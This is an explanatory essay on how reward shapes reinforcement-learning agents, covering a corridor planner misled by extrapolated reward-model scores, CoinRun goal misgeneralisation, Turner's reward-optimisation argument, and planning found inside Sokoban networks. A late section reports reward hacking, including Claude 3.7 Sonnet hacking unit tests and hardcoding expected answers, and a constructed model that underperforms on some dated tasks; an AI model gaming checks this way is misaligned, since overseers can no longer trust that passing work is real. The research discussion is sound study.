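# Agents that consult a reward or value model when choosing actions in unfamiliar states

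## Two ways reward can reach an action, with a worked example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. This kind of training has produced game-playing programs, walking robots and chat assistants. Once trained, some agents go straight from the situation to an action. Others consider possible outcomes, score each one, and take the action that leads to the best score. Psychologists draw much the same distinction in animals, between habitual and goal-directed behaviour.

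The two designs can behave identically in familiar situations, but they behave differently in unfamiliar ones. There, an agent that scores outcomes must score some for which it has no data, and nothing marks those scores as guesses.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes an expectation, once held by many people in AI safety, that capable agents trained on reward would try to get reward. It argues that reward is a signal that changes the agent during training ("reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent"), and that the trained agent need not value that signal. A note Turner added in September 2023 limits the essay to methods in which the agent has no model of its environment and training adjusts its behaviour directly, so the essay does not cover agents that compute scores while they act.

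### The vocabulary

A state is the condition of the world at one moment, an action is what the agent does there, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* lecture slides (2026) write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

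The reward function is the rule that assigns the true training reward to a state or action. It may be a few lines of code, a person's judgement or the result of a game. A reward model is a learned function that predicts this reward. Developers usually build one when the true reward is slow or expensive to obtain. In the procedure that *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* describes, they fit the reward model to a dataset until its expected error on that kind of data is low, then train a policy against it. Low error on that kind of data does not guarantee low error on other kinds.

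Reward is immediate, whereas value looks ahead. The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the standard definition:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over what may happen, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A mid-game chess position brings no reward, but its value may be high. A value model is a learned function that predicts the value of a state or of an action in a state. A model that predicts the value of an action in a state is usually written Q(s, a).

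An evaluator is whatever scores the options when an agent chooses an action. It can be a reward function, a reward model, a value model or the distance to a goal. A value model used only during training does not count as an evaluator here.

A world model is a simulator, given or learned, that predicts what follows from an action. An agent trained from sampled rewards without a separate world model is model-free. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) defines planning as using a world model to construct imagined trajectories or plans. In decision-time planning, the agent plans when it has to choose an action. It generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and acts on the best. In background planning, an algorithm trains the policy on experience simulated by the world model, and the agent later acts from the policy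 alone. Model-predictive control (MPC) is a common form of decision-time planning in which the agent plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first one and then plans again from the resulting state.

A novel state is unlike those on which the evaluator or policy was trained. An imagined state is one that a world model produces during planning, and it may be impossible in the real environment. An evaluator still gives a novel state a score, called an extrapolated score, but with no data from that state, the score depends on how the learned function generalises. Overestimation means that the score exceeds the true reward or value of the chosen option.

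### The two routes

Reward can affect an agent's actions through past training updates or through scores the agent consults when it acts. In the first case, the agent is rewarded for its actions during training, and the algorithm changes its weights so that similar actions become more or less likely. Once trained, the agent can act without access to the reward. In the second case, the agent compares numbers that represent reward or value and uses the comparison to choose an action. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) labels two ways of thinking about training "reward as selection" and "reward as incentivization". Selection fits the first case well, while incentivization, if it fits anything, fits an agent that predicts reward before acting.

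Policy-gradient methods are the plainest case of reward acting through updates. For every action in a sampled trajectory, the algorithm finds the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely, and moves the weights that way in proportion to the reward that followed. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its introductory course on the subject, derives the update as the average over trajectories of

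Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ

where Gₜ adds up the rewards R(s, a, s′) of all transitions from step t to the end. A transition is one move from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. The function R enters this formula only at transitions that belong to the trajectory.

Q-learning is also model-free, but what it learns is a table or network of action values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes the standard update after one transition with reward r as

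Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

with α for the learning rate. Reward again enters as a single number from a transition that took place. But when a Q-learner acts, it looks up the values of the available actions and (exploration aside) takes the largest. It has no world model and plans nothing, and it still consults an evaluator.

### A corridor with a door

In this example, an agent lives in a corridor with positions 0 to 10. At each step it can move one place left, stay, or move one place right, and its reward depends on where it ends up. The reward equals the position number from 0 to 5 and is −20 from 6 to 10. A door between 5 and 6 stays shut throughout training, so an agent that tries to move right from 5 stays there and receives a reward of 5.

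A linear reward model fitted to the training data has zero error at every position the agent has occupied, because the data lie exactly on the line "reward = position". At position 10, the model predicts a reward of 10.

After training, the door opens and learning is paused. The planner has a correct map of the corridor, including the open door. It considers all 3⁵ = 243 five-step sequences and scores each by the reward model's prediction for the final position, breaking ties in favor of the most direct sequence. It then executes one step and plans again, as in MPC. From position 5, only one sequence, five steps right, ends at position 10, which has the highest predicted reward within reach. The agent therefore moves to 6 and receives −20. This reward does not update the reward model, so the agent plans with the same predictions and continues to 10. It receives −100 in total over the five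 steps, whereas staying at 5 would have earned 25. At position 10, the reward model overestimates the reward by 30 points.

The agent's map is correct, its search finds the best-scoring plan, and its reward model fits all six training points exactly. The failure comes entirely from the five extrapolated scores, which result from fitting a straight line. A tent-shaped function, 5 − |s − 5|, fits the same six points but predicts 0 at position 10. With this function as the reward model, the planner stays at position 5.

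Three other agents are at position 5 when the door opens. The first is a planner with the same map and search, but it uses the true reward function as its evaluator. It compares 5 with −20 and stays.

A policy-gradient policy that observes only its position is harder to predict. While the door was shut, staying at 5 and pushing right at 5 had the same result and the same reward, so training did not favor either, and the random seed determined which action the weights favor. If they favor pushing right, this agent also walks through the open door. Its first step looks the same as the planner's from outside, but it comes from a leftover habit of pushing right rather than a prediction about position 10.

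With γ = 0.9 and enough training, the Q-learner's values at position 5 are 49 for moving left, 50 for staying and 50 for moving right, so the last two are tied. The value for moving right was correct while the door was shut but is now out of date. The agent uses extrapolated values only if it breaks the tie by moving right and reaches position 6, where a table still holds its initial entries and a network returns whatever it generalises to. The Q-learner cannot compare positions 6 and 10 from position 5, because it has no world model with which to simulate reaching them.

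The same walk can have different causes, so watching the agents does little to identify the cause. It helps more to change one thing at a time. One way is to change the true reward beyond the door, say from −20 to +50, and repeat training from the start. The other is to change only the trained agent's learned scores for positions 6 to 10, where it has any.

| Agent | What it consults when it acts | (a) True reward beyond the door altered | (b) Learned scores beyond the door altered |
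|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient policy | No evaluator | No change | No change; it has no such scores |
| Q-learner | Learned values of the actions at its present position | No change | Changes, but only once it stands beyond the door |
| Planner with learned reward model | Predicted rewards of positions up to five steps away | No change | Changes while it is still on the near side |
| Planner with true reward function | True rewards of positions up to five steps away | Changes; with +50 there it walks through | No change; it has no such scores |

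Changing a score changes the planner's choice only if it changes which option scores highest. If the prediction at position 10 fell from 10 to 9.5, the planner would still go there. Similarly, Wiewiora points out that adding the same constant to all of a Q-learner's values in a state doesn't change the probabilities of its actions, under either the greedy rule or the usual exploratory rules.

The top row of the table also needs a qualification. Many policy-gradient methods train a value model alongside the policy to make the updates less noisy, then stop using it, so altering it after training doesn't affect the agent's actions. But a large network might have learned to score options internally, even though nobody built an evaluator into it. The row holds only if the network has not learned to do this, which would need checking for a real network.

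### Why the reward beyond the door leaves no trace

The three "no change" entries in column (a) follow from a short proof. The proof covers any training algorithm that repeats the following step. The algorithm picks an action using the current weights, the current state and some random numbers. The environment returns a next state, and the reward function R returns a number for that transition. The algorithm then computes new weights from the old weights, its stored data, the transition, the reward and more random numbers.

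Suppose we run this twice with the same random seed, once with reward function R and once with R′. R′ equals R on every transition that occurs in the run with R, and can take any value on other transitions. We claim that the two runs have the same weights, stored data and state after every step.

At the start this holds, because the seed fixes the initial weights and the initial state. Suppose it holds after k steps. Both runs then choose the same action, since everything that feeds into the choice is the same, and the environment returns the same next state. So the run with R′ makes exactly the transition that the run with R made. On that transition the two functions agree, the same reward goes into the same update rule with the same other inputs, and the weights match after k + 1 steps as well. By induction they match at the end of training, down to the last digit. (On real hardware two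 runs with one seed can drift apart through rounding in parallel computation, but that happens with a single reward function too.)

In the corridor, R assigns a reward of −20 beyond the door, and R′ may assign +50 or a million there. No training step uses these rewards, so the trained weights cannot depend on them.

Wiewiora's proof has the same structure but a more surprising result. It compares two Q-learners. One receives extra shaping rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The other receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its initial values. Given the same sequence of experiences, both learners' values change by the same amounts at every step. They therefore choose actions in the same way under any rule that depends only on differences between values, even though their rewards differ on the transitions they visit.

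The invariance requires the training code to read the reward function only in states the agent has visited. Value iteration, a textbook algorithm, doesn't meet this condition. It keeps a table of all states, reads the reward of every one, and passes high values back from each state to its neighbours until the values stop changing. In Turner's contrasting example, value iteration makes the agent's policy head for a huge reward on the far side of the world, whether or not the agent has ever been near it. Value iteration on a map of the corridor with the door open would take full account of the −20.

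A state can be possible during training without ever being visited. The policy-gradient formula averages over every trajectory that has some chance of occurring, so if the door had been open one time in a million, the exact average would depend on the reward beyond it. An actual run estimates that average from samples, and if the door is closed in all of them, the reward beyond it doesn't affect the weights.

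*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a related theorem that is easy to confuse with the proof about seeds, but it concerns optimal policies rather than trained weights. If a policy has to be optimal only in a set of visited states, the reward outside the set is almost unconstrained, except that the reward for leaving the set may have to "compensate" for what lies beyond, so that leaving does not become the better choice. In the corridor with an open door, staying for a reward of 5 per step gives a discounted return of 50 when γ = 0.9. Staying remains optimal for any reward below 5 beyond the door, whether it is −20 or −20,000. A reward of 100 per step there would make crossing optimal, unless a penalty of at least 950 at the door cancelled the gain. The optimal policy on the near side therefore depends on the reward beyond the door,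 though that reward can vary widely without changing the policy. The trained weights do not depend on it at all, so a claim about the optimal policy for a reward function cannot be assumed to hold for a trained agent in states it has never visited.

### What follows for planners

The proof also applies to the reward model, which is trained on pairs of a position and a reward, all from positions 0 to 5. Changing the true reward beyond the door does not change these pairs, so the fitted line, the planner's scores and the path it takes all stay the same. The true reward beyond the door therefore has no more influence on the planner with a learned model than on the policy-gradient agent.

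The planner's actions depend on the reward model's current predictions, so it isn't just another bundle of habits. If the predictions for positions 6 to 10 are lowered to −20, the planner stays at position 5 without retraining. "The agent pursues reward" is true of this planner only if "reward" means the reward model's prediction rather than the reward function's output. The two are the same over the training data, so the ambiguity doesn't matter there.

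Turner writes that he had looked at a few setups with world models, that he thinks the main lessons carry over, and that the setup will strongly affect which values an agent acquires. The corridor example supports part of this. For the planner with a learned model, true reward still acts only through past updates, in this case updates to the reward model. But Turner's advice to picture the agent's behaviour simply as what past reinforcement built does not carry over, because no past reinforcement favoured position 10. The planner favoured it by comparing 10 and 5 on the spot.

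The line that matters, then, is whether the agent consults an evaluator at the moment of choice, and the familiar division between model-free and model-based methods does not track it. A Q-learner is model-free and consults its action values at every step. Dyna, an early architecture that Hamrick and colleagues give as the classic case of background planning, is model-based; if a policy-gradient method does the learning inside it, the resulting agent acts from a policy and consults nothing. (Simulated experience opens a side door, though. If the world model produces positions beyond the real door and a reward model scores them, extrapolated scores can get into the policy's weights during training.)

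Hamrick and colleagues note that decision-time planners often adapt quickly to new circumstances, while background planners, like model-free agents, are brittle outside their training data. In the corridor example, quick adaptation is harmful because the planner takes the newly open route at once, without further training, and its reward model can only extrapolate in a straight line on the other side. The more options such a planner compares, the larger the error in the winning score tends to be.

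Many real agents mix the two routes. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, learns its own world model, reward model, value model and policy, and uses all of them in a search before each move. Within the search, as He and colleagues describe it, the program repeatedly picks the action a that maximises

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(z, a))

where z is an imagined state, N(z, a) counts how often the search has already tried the action there, Σ N is the total for all actions in z, and c is a slowly growing weight. The Q term holds scores computed for this very decision. The π term carries habit, the probability that the trained policy gives to the action, and it fades for an action as the search tries that action more often.

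He et al. trained MuZero agents on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, and measured how well the learned world model predicts the rewards that a given way of acting will earn. The predictions got worse as the behaviour being evaluated became less like the behaviour that had collected the training data. The policy term offset part of the problem, because it keeps the search near actions for which the model is more accurate. A corridor planner with such a term, and a policy that had learned to stay at 5, would imagine few steps beyond the door, so it would be less likely to walk to 10. The term doesn't change the scores, though, and a search long enough for the policy term's influence to fade would reach them again.

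### When the agent goes on learning

So far, none of the agents has learned after the door opened. With online learning, an agent continues to train on the states and rewards it meets while acting, so its first step to position 6 adds a transition with a reward of −20 to the training data. Two training runs that differ only in the rewards beyond the door first diverge at this step, and the true reward there starts to affect every agent in the table that crosses.

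With a learning rate of 0.1 and initial values of zero at position 6, the single step lowers the Q-learner's value for moving right at position 5 from 50 to 43, so the agent stays at position 5 if it returns there.

How fast the planner recovers depends on its reward model. Suppose the training data contain 100 visits to each of the positions 0 to 5, and the planner refits its straight line after every step. The first −20 lowers the line's slope from 1 to 0.95. Higher positions still get higher scores, so the agent keeps walking. When it reaches 10, the far end, the slope is about 0.6. It stays there for seven more steps before the slope turns negative, and by then it has received −20 twelve times. It then walks left past 5 to 0, because a falling line is highest at its left end and a straight line cannot represent a rise followed by a drop. With only one training visit per position, the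 first −20 would have turned the agent round immediately, because there would have been less old data to outweigh it.

A more flexible reward model does better. Suppose the planner stores every observed reward in a table and uses the line only for positions it has never visited. It still walks to 10, because the predictions for the unvisited positions ahead stay high after each low reward. Once it has tried them all, it returns to 5 and stays there, having received nine rewards of −20.

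Both planners learn from their mistake because it was an overestimate, which led the agent to the place where the score could be checked. An underestimate can keep the agent away from that place. If the true reward beyond the door were +50 and the reward model predicted 0, the planner would stay at 5 and get no data from the far side. The error could then last forever unless something other than the planner's own scores sent the agent through the door.

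Correction also requires a way back. Suppose the door locks behind the agent after its first step. The −20 goes into the data as before, and the reward model eventually becomes accurate for positions 6 to 10. But every position the planner can now reach gives a reward of −20, so it has no better option even with an accurate model. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return from there is −200, compared with 50 on the near side. The data might still help another agent that trains on them before it reaches the door.

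## CoinRun: a model-free agent when the reward moves

In the corridor, the policy-gradient agent had no evaluator to mislead it, and whether it walked through the open door depended on a leftover habit. A much larger experiment of the same kind used CoinRun, a video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

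Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, to train an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and everything else gave 0. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to the end wall. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places and ran the agent without further training. It still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and kept going to the right-hand end.

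They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward function rewards. In the more familiar failure, the agent's skills fail and it gets stuck or dies.

The agent picks up many moved coins, because they often lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A policy that only moves or jumps to the right got it 55.50% of the time. They attribute the 3.63-point gap to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, which is plausible. They also show the agent jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper promotes Aligned AI's proprietary method, but this comparison doesn't depend on that method.

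### How much variety is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for moved coins far more often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it.

The 2% figure does not hold in every environment. In a maze game from the same study by Langosco and colleagues, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar grid worlds and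 varied the share of training levels in which the true goal and the proxy goal (here, the corner) called for different behaviour. In two of them, agents given ordinary training misgeneralised until that share reached about 10%, while in the third about 1% was enough to prevent it.

Their first theorem explains why separating the cheese from the corner in a small share of training levels may not be enough. Suppose the return in a level runs from 0 to 1, and the two are separated in 2% of training levels. An agent that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the other 98% and at most 1 in each of the rest, so its average shortfall is at most 0.02. Training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may therefore produce this agent, which fails when the cheese is not in the corner. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible. Which near-optimal agent training produces depends on the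 network and the algorithm.

They propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the agent's own. If the agent ignores the cheese, regret is high exactly where the cheese and the corner are apart, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will supply more of them. Their second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mix of levels from the same space. The methods they tested fall short of this ideal. The strongest one avoided misgeneralisation at every non-zero share they tried, down to 0.001%, when a solver computed the best achievable return in each level. When it used the highest return seen so far in a level instead, it did worse than ordinary training in one of the three worlds. The approach also assumes that designers can generate the rare levels and that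 the reward function is right in them.

### The value model learned something else

PPO trains a value model, often called the critic, alongside the policy but does not use it after training. In CoinRun the policy and critic shared their image-processing layers, so one might expect them to have learned the same thing.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the value model had learned by running it on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value model gave its highest scores just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

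So the policy had learned "move right", while the value model had learned something closer to "be at the wall". Training had not made the two consistent beyond the wall, because reaching the coin there had always ended the episode. An agent choosing actions by the value model's scores would have stayed at the wall or come back to it, but this one never did. The scores had shaped the policy during training but did not affect its choice of actions during the test.

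Consulting them wouldn't have helped much, either. A planner using this value model would presumably have walked past the coin to the wall and waited there, since the coin made no difference to any score. A reward model fitted to the same training levels would have faced the same ambiguity, because the coin and wall always appeared together when the reward arrived. Langosco and colleagues also warn that a policy might misgeneralise even when its value model has learned the true values, since the two can diverge.

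### What decides the action

The reward function was correct. The moved coin was still worth 10 at test time, but the policy had fixed weights and took in only the screen image, so the reward could not affect its actions. The agent would have pressed the same buttons if the moved coin had been worth −10 or 1,000. A rule giving a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end would also have matched the coin rule on every training transition, so by the invariance argument, both rules would have produced the same weights from the same seed. The training rewards therefore cannot establish whether this was a coin-seeking agent that failed or a right-moving agent that succeeded.

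When the coin is moved, the agent's behaviour therefore depends on how its policy generalises. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to pursue a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy's features are easier for the network to learn, or when the proxy gives more frequent feedback. Results from their Keys and Chests game suggest the second reason. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

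Such expectations are rough guides at best. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used PPO on mazes with coloured shapes, but their agents tended to favour shape over colour.

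More broadly, Brown and Young found that agents' preferences in novel states can be orderly even though nothing in training makes them so. They trained 108 agents to reach one object per maze, and then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. For each agent they fitted one score per object, so that the chance of choosing A over B is σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. Agents still favored a feature of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked it. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably.

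The researchers fitted the scores to the agents' choices. This doesn't show that the agents themselves consult scores, because a policy can choose consistently without computing them.

The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give for goal misgeneralisation is about behaviour too. It compares two probabilities for a trajectory τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

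The first probability averages over reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed policies d, called devices, that pursue no goal. The weights η are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second on average. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a mostly random path had a probability of 0.07. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

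So being model-free doesn't make an agent safe in novel states. The agent avoids one source of error because it doesn't act on an extrapolated score, but its policy still extrapolates. Langosco and colleagues think competent failures may be worse than incompetent ones, because an agent that keeps its skills can reach far worse states.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that pursues it?

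After 200 million steps of training on reward for coins, the CoinRun agent ran past them. This appears to vindicate Turner's claim, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes a policy and need not become its goal. The claim applies to this case because Turner listed PPO, in a 2023 note, among the methods the essay covers.

CoinRun gives Turner's argument only narrow support. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. His example is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. A reward optimizer would go for the button, but Turner expects that the robot would not, even once it understood what the button did, because training had strengthened its thoughts about trash, not about the button. CoinRun has no equivalent of the button that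 would let the agent get reward without doing the task. In its test, the agent can go to the coin, which completes the task and gives the reward, or to the right-hand end of the level, which does neither. The test shows that training on reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue reward, but it can't show how an agent able to represent reward would choose.

The obvious objection is that training favours policies that get high reward, so it should favour policies that aim for reward. Turner answers first that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that mainly pursue it. His second answer is that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. I think this answer is better because it doesn't rely on an analogy. CoinRun supports it, since every update that favoured getting the coin favoured going right just as much.

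In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect in a small language model. They fine-tuned it to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on only A-labelled questions, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on those questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions labelled B, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

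If the model is a mixture Σ wᵢπᵢ of fixed policies, and rᵢ is the average training reward of policy πᵢ, then gradient ascent on Σ wᵢrᵢ drives the weight of every policy whose reward is below the maximum towards zero. Behaviour outside the training tasks doesn't affect rᵢ, so the model adopts whatever the winning policy does there. The researchers planted the two characters by hand, and they don't claim that natural failures look like this. In another of their constructions, training on tasks marked 2025 left the model underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027, so online learning can repair each failure only after it occurs.

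In the 2022 essay, Turner partly grants a stronger version of the selection argument. Across a broad range of tasks, going right or picking up trash no longer predicts reward, and reward itself is one of the few things the tasks have in common. The 2% result is small-scale evidence for this, since breaking the link between the coin and the right-hand end was enough to make agents go for the coin, although the coin is an object in the game and not the reward signal.

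### What Turner kept and what he dropped

Language models that cheat on their tasks revived the dispute. In a review posted under the essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that no one should assume agents pursue reward by definition, but considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely. Järviniemi cites a real example, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the unit tests that check its code.

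Turner replied to this kind of example in a follow-up essay in December 2025. He says people use "reward hacking" to mean two different things. One is optimising the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function or searching for an input that maximises a reward model. The other is finding an unintended solution to the task, such as writing the expected test answers into the program. He argues that nearly everything observed so far is of the second kind, and that his 2022 essay was about the first. The distinction is sound, but it makes the original claim harder to test, because both motives can lead to the same cheating and, as Turner concedes, nobody can reliably tell why a model took an action. For example, a model that writes about getting "higher reward" in its reasoning may just mean doing well.

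Turner did give up one argument from 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent has learned nothing about reward at that stage. The second premise doesn't hold for language models, because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the first update, and training can strengthen them. Turner now rates direct reward optimisation as more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong if a published result showed a system that tampers with its reward signal and picks reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been trained on instructions or demonstrations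 to do so.

Other critics accept the argument for model-free training but say it covers the wrong agents. They argue that people making important decisions imagine outcomes and compare them, and that any highly capable AI system will do the same, choosing whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. But as the corridor planner shows, such an agent pursues its own predictions of reward, which may be badly wrong in novel states. The critics do have a point about the label "model-free", which describes how developers trained a network and doesn't rule out a search that the network learned on its own. Langosco and colleagues leave open whether their agents learned such a search, since goal misgeneralisation can occur with or without one.

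## Sokoban: a network trained without a planner that learned to plan

Researchers have looked for a learned search inside the networks of one family of model-free agents. The agents play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Sokoban is a common test of planning because the player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

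*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a layer whose memory is laid out as a grid. In this network, the grid has one cell per square of the board, and each cell holds 32 numbers, called channels. To update a cell, the layer uses the neighboring cells and a pooled summary of the whole grid. The version that most later work examines stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times, called "ticks", before each move. The memory carries over from one move to the next. The design has no built-in component that simulates moves or searches a tree.

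The network is trained with a policy-gradient method. Like PPO in CoinRun, this method trains a value model alongside the policy and doesn't use it after training, so the agent isn't designed to consult an evaluator when it chooses actions. The reward is 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty per step.

The network plays Sokoban as if it had learned to plan. After a billion training steps it solved 99% of test levels, while an earlier agent designed around forward simulations solved 84% in the same setup. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it more computation on the same board. Guez and colleagues defined planning by outward signs like these, but a large stock of good rules of thumb might also produce them.

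### Reading the plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of planning, under which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and guessed that its memory would hold, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

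To check, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a network's internal activations as input. Each probe takes the 32 numbers in one cell and predicts up, down, left, right or never. It has only 160 parameters, too few to solve Sokoban, and probes applied to the raw board did far worse. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they formed routes from boxes to targets, and often a complete solution early in the level.

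A probe can pick up information that the network stores but doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box had a short and a long route to its target. The agent normally chose the short route. They then added the probe's "never" pattern to cells on the short route and a direction pattern to the start of the long one. The agent switched to the long walk in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they altered, and to the long box route in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size caused the switch in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

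Their corridor levels test the effect of thinking time. Each level has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the mouth with a box beside it. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two at 10 squares and three at 14. The probes show that longer corridors take more steps because the planned path grows backwards from the far end, and the agent avoids the bad push only once the path has reached the mouth.

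The network is easy to steer on hand-made levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC for two billion steps and tested it on the hardest standard levels. Their box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations through this probe changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. Editing the player's planned walk worked in only 7% of cases, which suggests that the network plans the box moves first and fits the walking around them.

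The researchers also noticed the agent pacing in circles before touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Forcing it to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent's next 30 or more moves were the same as they had been after the circle in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore mostly give the network time to compute, and it learned to make them from training on reward alone.

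### How a path grows and dies

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in the same trained network's weights. They found that many single channels show the direction of a planned move, with no probe needed. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the same was done to the other 37.

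A path starts when filters that read the board raise the activation beside boxes and targets. The recurrent weights then copy each activation one square further along its direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. These weights encode how a move changes position, so they form part of a world model that the network's designers did not build in. The weights for turning a corner are weaker, so paths run straight until something blocks them.

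Walls contribute negative activations, which the same copying weights spread back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps and leaves room for another route. The researchers tested this by making the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a path through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a path was about to shrink. The path survived in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves and 49% in channels for imminent ones.

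When two directions compete at the same square, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers deleted the weights linking the two directions, both routes stayed active. This winner-takes-all structure had formed by 19 million training steps, under 1% of the total. In four more networks trained from other random seeds, the researchers found the path-extending weights in all four and the inhibition in most.

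### Paths, comparisons and scores

These results are relevant to three increasingly strong claims: the network represents a future path, it compares several paths, and it scores them with something like reward.

The claim that these networks represent plans internally is among the best established in this field. Two teams found planned paths in separately trained networks, and both changed the agent's moves by changing those paths. A network doesn't need to be recurrent to hold a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues read plans for moving the boxes from a network without memory about as accurately as from a recurrent one, though the network without memory cannot improve its plan from one step to the next.

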